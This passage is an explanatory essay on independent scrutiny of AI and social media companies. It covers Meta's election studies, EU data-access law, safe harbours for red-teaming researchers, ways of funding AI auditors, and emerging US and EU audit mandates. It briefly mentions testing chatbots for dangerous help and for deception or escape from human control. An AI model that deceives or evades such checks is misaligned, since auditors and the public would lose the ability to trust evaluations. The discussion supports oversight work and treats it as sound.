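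Wagner judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but did not consider the project a model for future collaborations, because the academics had "independence by permission". Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) claimed that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence". The two accounts differ less than they seem to. The difficulty was that Meta had decided what to promise, although University of Wisconsin-Madison's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape political views* reports that Wagner found it had mostly kept its promises.

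Meta also knew much more about its data than its partners did. For one paper, a team of partners asked for data on who follows whom, and Meta's researchers said no. After a journal had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that the team could have used network data after all, because another paper in the project was using a different kind of network data. Wagner could not tell whether this was a misunderstanding. Former employees said that Meta's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information.

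The order of publication probably helped Meta as well. Its researchers recommended finishing the platform experiments first, and told Wagner that these were the least likely to find large effects. There was also an innocent reason to start with them, since experiments are quicker to analyse than studies that combine several sources of data. The first four papers came out in July 2023, to headlines suggesting that Facebook had not ruined politics. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said they added to research showing little evidence that the platforms' key features "alone" cause harmful polarisation. Wagner thought this went beyond the findings, and pointed out that nobody serious had claimed social media was the only cause.

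A more damaging dispute arose later, when Bak-Coleman and colleagues wrote that Meta had introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the study, and that these had reduced the amount of such content. The journals' editors and reviewers did not know about the measures when they accepted the papers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting air filters to a factory only while someone measures its pollution.

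The random assignment still worked, so the experiments remain a fair test of the feeds people had during those months, but they are weaker evidence about Facebook's algorithm in normal times. If the measures had improved the usual feed, replacing it with a chronological one would have made less difference than at other times. In a similar study with an AI company, asking the model test questions every day, like those in a cross-provider experiment, could reveal such a change even if the company did not mention it.

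Bak-Coleman and colleagues also accuse Meta of using a lower standard of evidence for findings that favor the company. In one of the 2020 studies, leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this large if there were no real effect, was 0.015. Correcting for the number of outcomes tested raised it to 0.076, so the researchers did not count the result as significant. In its own research on well-being, Meta had accepted any p-value below 0.1 as evidence of a benefit. The correction was sound practice for a study with many outcomes, but the lenient threshold in Meta's own research needs justification.

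Meta had not arranged a comparable partnership for the 2024 election, according to Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta’s Break Glass Measures*.

### When the shared data are wrong or incomplete

Social Science One had already shown how much can go wrong even when a company agrees to share data. Researchers waited almost two years for Facebook's data. After publishing several papers, they learned that the dataset was missing nearly half of the users it should have included. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see no sign that Facebook did this on purpose, but researchers had no other source to check the data against.

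A company can also steer a study by sharing only some of its data. In a more recent project with the Center for Open Science, a non-profit that promotes transparent research, Meta agreed to give four laboratories data about teenagers' use of Instagram. The laboratories are not allowed to ask what posts the teenagers saw, so they could not detect a difference like the one Meta found in its internal research. That research found that "eating disorder adjacent" material made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body-image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for others. An AI company could similarly tell researchers how long people talk to its chatbot but withhold what the chatbot says to them.

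### Conversations that users hand over

Researchers can get conversations directly from users, without going through the company. A volunteer can export a chat history from their account or install a browser extension that records answers as they appear. The extension captures answers that would otherwise be lost, but it will usually miss what people do in phone apps.

Researchers who collect donated conversations see the raw text and can publish without anyone's approval, but they have far less data than a company does. Suppose 2,000 volunteers donate 100 conversations each, and severe distortions of reality are as common as in Anthropic's study. The 200,000 conversations would contain about 150 such cases, or 30 per company if the volunteers were spread evenly over five chatbots. A difference between 30 cases at one company and 40 at another could easily be due to chance. Donations are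 better suited to studying common behaviour, such as which news sources a chatbot cites.

The volunteers also differ from typical users, and they may delete their most embarrassing conversations before handing over the rest. The conversations they share may mention friends and relatives who haven't consented. The text also doesn't show what hidden instructions the chatbot had, or whether the company was experimenting on that user at the time.

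### What European law compels companies to share

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to share data with researchers who study "systemic risks". These include harm to elections, public debate, fundamental rights, public health and children. A study of how a chatbot treats political parties in a European election would fit this definition well, but one about an American election probably would not.

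Article 40 gives researchers access to two kinds of data. They can apply to the company for data that is already public on the service if they are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and keep the data secure. Staff of non-profit organisations can qualify for this access. To get internal data, researchers need a regulator to approve them as "vetted researchers". They must meet the same conditions, belong to a research organisation and publish their results free of charge.

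The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) explain how vetting works. Researchers can apply in their own country, but the regulator where the company has its EU base decides, normally within 80 working days. If the regulator approves, it sends the company a formal request and sets the conditions of access. It might let the researchers download the data, or make them work inside a secure system that the data never leave. The company can ask for changes, for instance because the data do not exist. A commercial secret may justify tighter security but is not automatically grounds for refusal. The company can also ask for mediation, which does not bind the regulator.

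The main difference from the Meta partnership, in which the company set the limits, is that under Article 40 a public authority sets them and has to give reasons for turning researchers down. But researchers still depend on the company to supply complete data, and they have to request specific data without knowing what the company collects, as the Weizenbaum Institute points out. Companies are supposed to publish catalogues of their data, but these need not list everything.

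The early results have been discouraging. On the day the application portal opened in October 2025, a team from two Dutch universities applied for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. The European Commission was already investigating TikTok over election risks. In February 2026 the Irish regulator rejected the application on five of seven criteria. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026), written by two of the applicants, explains why. The team had failed even to prove that they were researchers, because their documents were not in an official language of Ireland. They had also said too little about security and about why they needed the data.

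Goanta and Iamnitchi had treated the application like a request for a research grant, but it was a legal procedure. They now advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. They think the burden is partly justified, because people would be alarmed if such sensitive data came without strict safeguards. A standing body could keep these specialists on staff and reuse what it learned from each application. It would first have to qualify as a research organisation, which might be difficult if it mainly audits companies.

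Few others have got further. Before the scheme began, the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán (2025), surveyed researchers, and 103 of them planned 602 applications in the first year (*The DSA Two Year On and What's Next*, by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran). By 19 May 2026, regulators across the EU had received 49 applications, some about AI features (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). No researcher had obtained any data by then (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026).

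Access to public data depends heavily on which company receives the request. According to conference notes on snurb.info, a media researcher's website, X rejected about three-quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three-quarters. The Commission has fined X, and in October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had also failed to give researchers adequate access.

Compelled sharing can work better than this. Morten, Nicholas and Viljoen (2024) recommend learning from medicine, where scandals over hidden drug trials led to a mix of legal duties and experimental sharing programmes. They call the result imperfect but successful, though it took years and the industry protested.

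### ChatGPT and AI search under the Act

The Commission designated ChatGPT a "Very Large Online Search Engine" on 31 August 2026, making it the first chatbot to face these extra duties. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can answer with or without searching the web. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, so at the end of 2026 researchers cannot yet use Article 40 to demand its internal data. The Irish regulator, which rejected the TikTok request, will decide on applications for ChatGPT's data.

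It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the designation is based on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use the search function, and that most use of ChatGPT does not involve search. If a voter asks ChatGPT to compare two parties' tax plans and it searches the web, the answer clearly falls under the Act, but OpenAI could argue that an answer drawn only from training does not. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI must also assess.

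Mast (2026), in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, considers the designation defensible but expects its consequences to depend on how the Commission applies it, because ChatGPT works differently from an ordinary search engine. For example, the right to public data may give researchers very little unless regulators decide that they may collect chatbot answers by sending automated questions. Anyone can collect public posts from a social network, but a chatbot's answer normally appears to one person.

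AI answers inside a search engine are easier to fit into the law. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, are part of a service the Commission had already designated. Google assessed their risks before launching them in the EU, according to MLex's *Google’s AI Overviews face EU compliance review under EU’s DSA*. In the first week of the new rules, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch requested internal data on how many people still visit websites after a search and how many just read the summary. It wants to know whether the summaries are taking readers away from news sites. By September 2026, Vermeulen and Lemoine described the group as already using vetted access for this, which would make it one of the first to get such access.

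These duties don't apply to chatbots with fewer than 45 million monthly users in the EU. To compare all the leading providers, researchers would therefore still need voluntary cooperation or donated conversations for some of them.

### Researchers who work without permission

Anyone who collects data without a company's consent can lose access or be sued. New York University's Ad Observatory asked volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded the political advertisements Facebook showed them. Facebook demanded in 2020 that the project stop, and closed the researchers' accounts the following year, saying that it was protecting users' privacy. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, after the group used automatically collected posts to report a rise in hate speech under Elon Musk's ownership. A federal judge dismissed the suit in 2024, but defending a lawsuit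 can harm a small organisation even if it wins.

Companies can also pressure researchers through the terms on which they supply data. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) describes how X ended free research access in 2023 and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts, a year later. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, X told some researchers to delete all the data they had already collected or pay $42,000 a month. Platforms' terms also typically require researchers to delete any post that the platform has removed. This respects the privacy of people whose posts were removed, but it also takes the worst material out of researchers' data, so studies will underestimate how much there was.

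The terms of service for consumer chatbots commonly forbid collecting answers automatically or bypassing safeguards. A monitoring body that tests the public product as well as the API could therefore lose its accounts at any time, including during an election. Researchers who test whether a chatbot will help with something dangerous are at even greater risk, because their questions look like those of someone who wants the help.

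A safe harbour would protect such work. Brandon Silverman proposes one for the automatic collection of social media data in the public interest in *Why Commercial Tools Can Scrape Social Media But Researchers Can’t* (Tech Policy Press). He notes that corporations can already buy detailed monitoring of what people post about their brands, while academics who study social media's effects on democracy cannot get the same data. For AI, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that companies promise not to sue researchers who test models in good faith, and not to close their accounts. Researchers need both promises because a ban alone can end a project.

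Companies have good reason to be cautious. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, an academic used a personality quiz to gather data on millions of Facebook users, and the data ended up with a political consultancy. Chatbot conversations can be more intimate than anything in that quiz. A criminal looking for instructions could also claim to be a researcher, and a company that had promised never to close researchers' accounts might have to let the criminal continue.

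Most of these concerns apply to some kinds of research much more than others. Asking a chatbot the same 300 political questions every week doesn't expose anyone's private life or teach anyone to build a weapon. A safe harbour could cover this work almost automatically, up to an agreed number of questions. It could set stricter conditions, such as consent and secure storage, for researchers who collect other people's conversations. It could require those who try to break the safeguards to prove who they are and report any serious weakness privately before publishing it.

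If researchers have to register their accounts with the company, it could give those accounts better answers than the public gets. A standing body could keep the register instead, and identify an account to the company only if the company tried to close it. The company would have to trust the body to admit only genuine researchers, and would need a way to suspend an account immediately if it seemed to be causing serious harm. The body could then review the suspension within a few days, so that a mistaken suspension would not end a year of monitoring.

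## Who pays, and what payment does to findings

An organisation that audits developers, monitors chatbots and runs experiments needs a steady income, and the people who provide it may influence what it reports. Their influence depends largely on whether they also choose the auditor and whether they can stop paying after an unwelcome finding. The table compares seven possible payers. The last column gives the bias to expect from each payer's incentives, though the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

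| Who pays | Who selects the auditor | Who can cut the money | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| The audited company | The company | The company | Towards a favourable verdict |
| A voluntary industry fund | The fund's managers | Member companies, by leaving | Away from findings that embarrass the whole industry |
| A compulsory levy on developers | A public or independent body | Lawmakers | Towards whatever lawmakers want examined |
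| Insurers | The insurer | The insurer | Towards losses the insurer would have to cover |
| Customers | Large customers | Customers | Towards faults in the products they buy |
| Philanthropy | Usually the organisation itself | Donors | Towards subjects that worry donors |
| General taxation | The government | The government | Away from findings that embarrass the government |

### When the audited company pays

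In other industries, the audited company normally chooses and pays its auditor, an arrangement called *auditee pays*. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. An auditor hired this way wants repeat business, and a company that dislikes a strict auditor can look for a lenient one.

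The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron until Enron collapsed in 2001. According to Brundage and colleagues, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so Andersen could end up auditing work it had helped design. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) says that Andersen ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client. American law has since restricted the consulting that auditors can sell to the companies they audit, but those companies still pay for the audits. *Accounting's Big Lie*, by the American watchdog group POGO, calls this "a fundamental conflict of interest".

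Credit ratings are a better guide than Enron, a single extreme case, to how much payment distorts ordinary audits, because some rating agencies are paid by the companies they rate and others by investors. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared how the two kinds of agency rated the same companies. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake. Different methods alone would not obviously explain why the gap grew with the money involved.

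Some AI evaluators think that developers should pay. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo generally asks for a fair market price because it wants evaluation to become a well-functioning industry. Apollo refuses any fee that depends on the result, accepts no other grants or investments from companies it evaluates, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, says in *We are committed to transparency* that it charges "to avoid subsidizing private actors". This concern is reasonable, because if a charity tests a rich company's model for free, its donors are paying for part of the company's safety work.

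Apollo's rules prevent a company from buying a particular result, but Apollo may still want the next contract. Losing a client matters more to a specialist in frontier AI, which may have only six potential clients, than to an accounting firm, which can look for another among thousands of companies. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend any one way of paying auditors. At AAL-2 they ask auditors to have several sources of income and to disclose their terms, and at AAL-3 they would require the money to come from someone other than the audited company.

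### The trial in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues tested what happens when the audited company neither chooses nor pays the auditor. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, India, ordered yearly audits of industrial plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired an auditor, who was supposed to measure its pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. The regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years and could ban those that filed false reports.

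These safeguards did not work. Plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480), but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The trial covered 473 plants over two years. In about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers made several changes at once. They assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Independent engineers then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the engineers' received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

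Near the end of the second year, the engineers also visited plants audited under the old system, and the auditors did not expect these visits. The auditors had reported that only 7% of readings for fine dust and soot from boilers exceeded the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors had reported 73% of readings in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19% for the engineers.

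Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest firms. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of the dust readings under the new system still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings.

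More accurate reports also cut average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. These plants had the most to fear, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for extreme violations. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. An AI audit would probably have a similarly uneven effect if regulators or customers reacted only to the worst findings.

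The researchers introduced their changes together, so the trial cannot show that changing who pays would have been enough. They doubt that higher pay alone would have achieved much, because auditors could have kept the money and continued as before. Auditors reported much more pollution when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. The central pool also contained money raised for the study, so the trial did not test a levy on the plants.

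The results convinced Gujarat's regulator. In 2015 it issued guidelines that require random assignment of auditors, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* reports that auditors now receive a predetermined fee. Accounting Today's *Study finds selecting auditors randomly leads to financial improvement* describes a later study that also supported random selection.

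An AI regulator could easily copy the central pool, but random assignment would be harder because there are so few qualified evaluators and they specialise in different areas, such as biology or deception. Back-checks would be harder still. An engineer can measure the same chimney again ten days later. A second team of AI auditors could rerun tests on a saved copy of the model and check a sample of the logs, but it could not check a judgement such as "the risk of catastrophe is low" against a known correct answer. A bonus for accuracy would therefore work only for the parts of an audit that someone can repeat.

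### Industry funds and levies

Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund that would choose and pay assessors. Each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, and philanthropists could also contribute. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The first money would come through the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies.

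Under this plan, no company could dismiss the assessor auditing it, but a company could still refuse to join the fund, or leave it after a bad report. If one company provided 40% of the fund's income, its departure would force the fund to cancel audits of its rivals too, so the managers would have a strong reason to keep it happy. A reserve equal to two years' spending would reduce this pressure by giving the fund time to replace the money.

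A voluntary fund may also avoid questions that all its members dislike. The companies might pay for tests of biological risk, where a good result helps them sell their models, but not for a study of their political influence. Putting outsiders in charge of the research agenda would help if the companies could not replace them.

A compulsory levy would stop companies from leaving or staying out. Brundage and colleagues say that even a small levy could pay for a large expansion of AI auditing. The main drawback is that lawmakers have to pass it, and they can later reduce it or spend the money on something else. They could make such changes harder by fixing the rate in law and sending the money directly to the auditing body, so it would not have to ask for its budget every year.

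### Insurers and customers

An insurer that underestimates a risk loses money, so it has a reason to want an accurate audit. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues consider insurers "natural principals" for auditors. In *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026), Brundage suggests that insurers might require an audit before they cover an AI company or a business that depends on its models.

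Insurers have a financial interest in accurate findings only about losses they would have to cover. If a policy pays out at most $1 billion, a disaster that costs society $100 billion costs the insurer no more than one that costs $1 billion. And no one can make an insurance claim because a chatbot gave millions of voters slanted answers. Koivula and Tlaie add that the potential harms of AI are global and could affect many policyholders at once, which makes them harder to insure than car accidents. They argue that insurers will have enough reason to demand audits only if the law makes clear who is liable. A developer could also switch to an insurer with less demanding auditors, which would bring back some of the problems of the auditee-pays model.

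Customers have a more direct interest in whether a product works. A hospital could pay for a limited audit to check a developer's medical claim. If 100 hospitals shared the cost, each would pay $3,000 to $6,000 at the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate. But each hospital would save money by letting the others pay and then reading the published result. The hospitals that paid could prevent this by keeping the result to themselves, but then the public would learn nothing from it.

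Customers also have little reason to investigate a model that the developer uses only internally, or one that harms people who never bought it. Investors might care about more of the company, since a scandal anywhere in it could reduce the value of their shares. Kahn reports that Brundage expects some of them to demand audits. But investors might still prefer to keep a damaging finding private until they had sold their shares.

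### Donors and research funders

Philanthropists pay for much of this work. By January 2026, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff over two years, Kahn reports. The full amount would be about $460,000 per employee per year, including costs other than salaries. AVERI's donors include foundations such as Coefficient Giving, private individuals and the AI Underwriting Company, a specialist insurer that writes standards for AI and sees audits as a way to check compliance with them.

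AVERI accepts credits for using models but no cash from frontier developers, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). It accepts gifts from the developers' current and former employees, except executives. Brundage told Kahn that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. Some may own shares in the companies, so a damaging audit could cost them money.

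METR used to accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It excluded gifts from senior decision-makers and kept the total below half of its funding, but its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, still listed the donations among METR's conflicting incentives. METR has since tightened the rule, and its *Why donate?* states that it cannot accept donations made by frontier AI company employees or at their direction.

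METR relies mainly on donations and has never taken funding from AI companies. Its largest gifts include about $17 million from the Audacious Project, a philanthropic programme, according to PulseAugur's *METR and RAND receive $38M from Audacious Project for AI safety evaluations*. METR's website also lists support from the UK AI Security Institute and a contract with the European AI Office that provides a small part of its income. Money limits how fast METR can grow, because it has to compete for researchers with companies that pay very high salaries.

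AVERI says that no donor provides most of its funding, but losing a donor that provides less than half could still do serious damage. If one donor provided 40% of AVERI's planned budget of $6.5 million a year, its departure would cost AVERI $2.6 million a year, enough to pay for more than five of the 14 staff. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, combines grants with contracts from government agencies and companies such as Google, according to its *Support us* page. The contracts make it less dependent on donors but tie it financially to a frontier developer.

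Donors can also bias a field without asking anyone to change a finding. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe *industrial selection*, in which companies fund honest researchers whose views already suit the company. These researchers then publish more and win promotion, which makes their views more prominent. In medicine, studies funded by the makers of drugs and devices routinely report better results for those products than other studies do. Scientists with tobacco funding were less likely to link second-hand smoke to lung cancer, and reviewers with funding from the soft drinks industry were much more likely to find no clear link between sugar and obesity.

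These comparisons cannot show whether money changed a particular scientist's conclusions or went to scientists who would have reached them anyway. Either way, the effect on a reader of the whole literature is much the same. Companies can also pay for sound research that draws attention away from their products. Coca-Cola funded research on how lack of exercise contributes to obesity. Google, Facebook and Twitter funded or assisted studies of labels that discourage users from sharing false posts. These studies tended to present misinformation as a problem of users' behaviour instead of the platforms' design.

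An AI developer could do the same by funding many good studies of whether people check chatbots' answers, but no studies of how it writes its models' default instructions. Philanthropists can create a similar imbalance. A donor who fears that AI will escape human control may pay for tests of deception and leave research on local news to other funders. Long-term gifts that recipients can spend as they like would reduce this problem, but donors would still decide who received them.

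### Public money

Governments can afford far more than most charities. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues put the UK AI Security Institute's funding at £66 million a year and its technical staff at more than 100. They estimated that METR had between 21 and 50 employees and Apollo Research between 15 and 20. They also wrote that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had far fewer resources than the UK institute, but they gave no budget for it.

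Public auditors also respond to whoever controls their budget. *Audit Centralization and Audit Quality* examines a 2016 reform in which six Chinese provinces took control of city auditors' budgets and staffing. Detection of suspicious spending rose by more than 50% relative to provinces that did not change their system. Detection also improved in cities that kept their existing auditors, so the study attributes the change to stronger incentives and more resources rather than to better auditors. Because the provinces took over budgets and staffing together, the study cannot show how much control of the budget mattered by itself.

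City officials in that study had a reason to discourage audits of their own spending. A national government usually has less to lose when an auditor criticises an AI company, but it may want the company to invest in the country or supply its armed forces. The conflict is more direct when the auditor studies political information, because a minister could cut its budget after it reports that chatbots treat the government too kindly. Funding fixed for several years would protect the work better than a yearly grant, and a body with both public and private money could survive the loss of either.

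### Is free model access a form of payment?

METR receives no fee from the companies it assesses, but it does receive what it calls "significant free tokens". Companies charge for model use by the token, which is a small piece of text. METR uses the free tokens for evaluations, research and engineering.

A developer that lets an auditor test a model for free is supplying the thing to be tested, as a carmaker might lend a car to a crash laboratory. If the developer charged for access, it could discourage testing by raising the price. Kahn notes that the European code of practice requires companies to give outside evaluators free access to models that could pose systemic risks. This access is not a gift, because the company cannot withdraw it without breaking its commitment.

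Free tokens for an assessor's everyday research are closer to a donation. If an organisation's 30 researchers each used $200 worth of a company's models per working day, the tokens would be worth $1.5 million over 250 days, and the company could stop providing them at any time. Barnes acknowledged that several companies gave METR free access for research even when it was not evaluating their models, and also listed this as a conflicting incentive. AVERI faces the same issue. Brundage says Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have all offered it credits.

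An assessor could publish the value of the free tokens it receives from each company, separating those it uses to test that company's models from those it uses for other work. It could then pay for the tokens for other work itself, or at least make sure it could afford to if a company cut it off. Having several suppliers would help with that work, because the assessor could switch to another company's model, but it would not help when the task was to test a particular company's model.

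Even if METR paid for its tokens, it would still depend on the companies' cooperation. In a note to its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote that its need for good working relationships had affected the project's design and some smaller decisions. Companies could withdraw without anyone telling the public. METR objected to redactions only when it considered them important, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its assessment.

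METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out poorly supported criticism is often good practice. But readers cannot tell whether METR would have been equally cautious with favourable claims. Only a right of access that does not depend on the company's goodwill would remove this pressure, and no funding model provides one.

### An illustrative budget

Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that a limited audit (AAL-1) would cost between $300,000 and $600,000 and a moderate one (AAL-2) $1 million or more. Suppose six developers each have one moderate audit and two limited audits a year. The table adds the cost of repeating 20% of the work, as in Gujarat, assuming that repeated work costs as much as the original.

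| Illustrative yearly cost | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six moderate audits at $1 million | $6.0 million | $6.0 million | $6.0 million |
| Twelve limited audits at $300,000, $450,000 or $600,000 | $3.6 million | $5.4 million | $7.2 million |
| All audits | $9.6 million | $11.4 million | $13.2 million |
| Repeating 20% of the work | $1.9 million | $2.3 million | $2.6 million |
| Total | $11.5 million | $13.7 million | $15.8 million |

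The audits alone would cost about $11 million a year. The figure could easily be higher, because $1 million is the bottom of the range for a moderate audit. If each moderate audit cost $2 million, the middle estimate for all audits would rise to $17.4 million. AAL-3 would cost several million dollars a year for each company. Queries for a year's monitoring and payments to participants in one cross-provider experiment would add roughly $1.3 million, excluding staff pay.

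Koivula and Tlaie's fund could pay for all this many times over. In 2025 they estimated capital spending at the top companies to be between $19 billion and $100 billion each. A contribution of 0.05% would therefore raise about $10 million to $50 million per company, which they note is similar to what large American companies pay for their financial audits.

At that rate, every $100 billion of spending produces $50 million. If the six developers and the parent companies that build their data centres together spend $600 billion on AI in 2026, the fund would collect $300 million, about 26 times the $11.4 million cost of the audits. The $600 billion is an assumed round number, and the companies' published totals also include spending unrelated to AI. Even $23 billion of combined spending would cover the audits.

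The rate could therefore be much lower. A contribution of 0.005% would raise $30 million on the same assumption, enough for the audits, the repeat checks and considerable research on informational effects. Raising much more at the start might do harm. Brundage and colleagues doubt that existing organisations could meet demand if every developer wanted the most demanding audits, so extra money might go to inexperienced auditors or drive up salaries. A single fund with $300 million a year would also be so important to evaluators that few would want to criticise how it was run.

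How the fund calculates each company's share matters more than the rate it charges. If it charges a percentage of capital spending, two companies with equally powerful models could pay very different amounts. A developer that builds its own data centres has enormous capital spending, while one that rents computing power may record most of the cost as an operating expense. Charging a percentage of all spending on AI computing, whether owned or rented, would be fairer, but the fund would need someone to check the companies' figures.

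## Who can require audits, and who checks the auditors

A law can give auditors a right of access, which funding from donors or industry cannot. By December 2026, one American state had passed such a law for frontier developers, but audits under it do not start until 2028. Until then, outside checks in the United States depend on the companies' own pledges.

### The rules so far

Illinois adopted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in July 2026. The Act covers companies that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations. Each must publish a *frontier AI framework*, which explains how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and hire an outside auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the audit requirement a first, with no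 equivalent in California or New York.

The federal government has so far preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is Trump's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks them, and a board committee that receives the reports. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that in early December the companies agreed to hire their external auditors by the end of the month.

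In Europe, companies that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to have independent evaluators assess models that pose systemic risks. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding.

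The most detailed audit proposal in the U.S. Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Under the bill, an auditor would examine whether a large developer follows its own framework. For the very largest developers, an *independent verification organisation* (IVO), a government-licensed private body, would also judge whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. The table uses the bill's July text, which Trahan has since revised.

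| Instrument | Who is covered | Measured against | Who checks | From when | Where the results go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers above $500 million in yearly revenue | The Act's rules, including the company's own framework | A third party the company hires | 1 January 2028 | The public gets a summary and a redacted report |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | The risks named in the Code and the company's own limits | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Already in use | The EU's AI Office gets a report, and the public gets a summary where needed |
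| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX | Whether the company's controls work | An external auditor or evaluator | Hired by 31 December 2026 | A committee of the company's board |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI | The company's own framework | A third party the company hires | A year after the bill becomes law | The public gets a summary and a redacted report |
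| FRONTIER Act, adequacy assessment | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI | Whether the safeguards are good enough | A licensed IVO the company hires | Up to a year after the first suitable IVO gets its licence | The government and the company, at least every six months |

The accord takes effect soonest, but a company can keep its December promise just by signing a contract. Stan points out that the companies have set no date for finishing an audit. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord.

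The FRONTIER Act would be much slower. If Congress passed the July text on 1 January 2027, the Commerce Department would have until the end of June to write the licensing rules. If it licensed the first verifier in December 2027, the largest developers would have until December 2028 to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until mid-2029. A developer could release several generations of models in that time.

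The penalties also differ. Latham & Watkins note that only the Illinois attorney general can enforce that state's Act, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Brundage and colleagues expect a single moderate audit to cost about as much as the maximum first fine, so the fine alone would not deter a company that had something to hide. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, lists a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation per day, or $365 million for a violation that lasts a year.

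Both texts set the threshold at 10^26 calculations, which may become too high as better training methods let developers build equally capable models with less computing power. The FRONTIER Act would require officials to consider such improvements when they review the threshold, but it would only let them raise it. If a company trained a dangerous model with half the threshold amount of computing power, officials would have to ask Congress to bring that model under the law.

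Two newer bills would give the government a larger role. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them with the revised FRONTIER Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies. Illinois lets a developer satisfy state law by complying with future federal rules if these include audits at least as strict as the state's.

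None of the bills has become law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. But industry opposition may be weakening. In September OpenAI backed parts of the FRONTIER Act, its first support for a federal audit mandate, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

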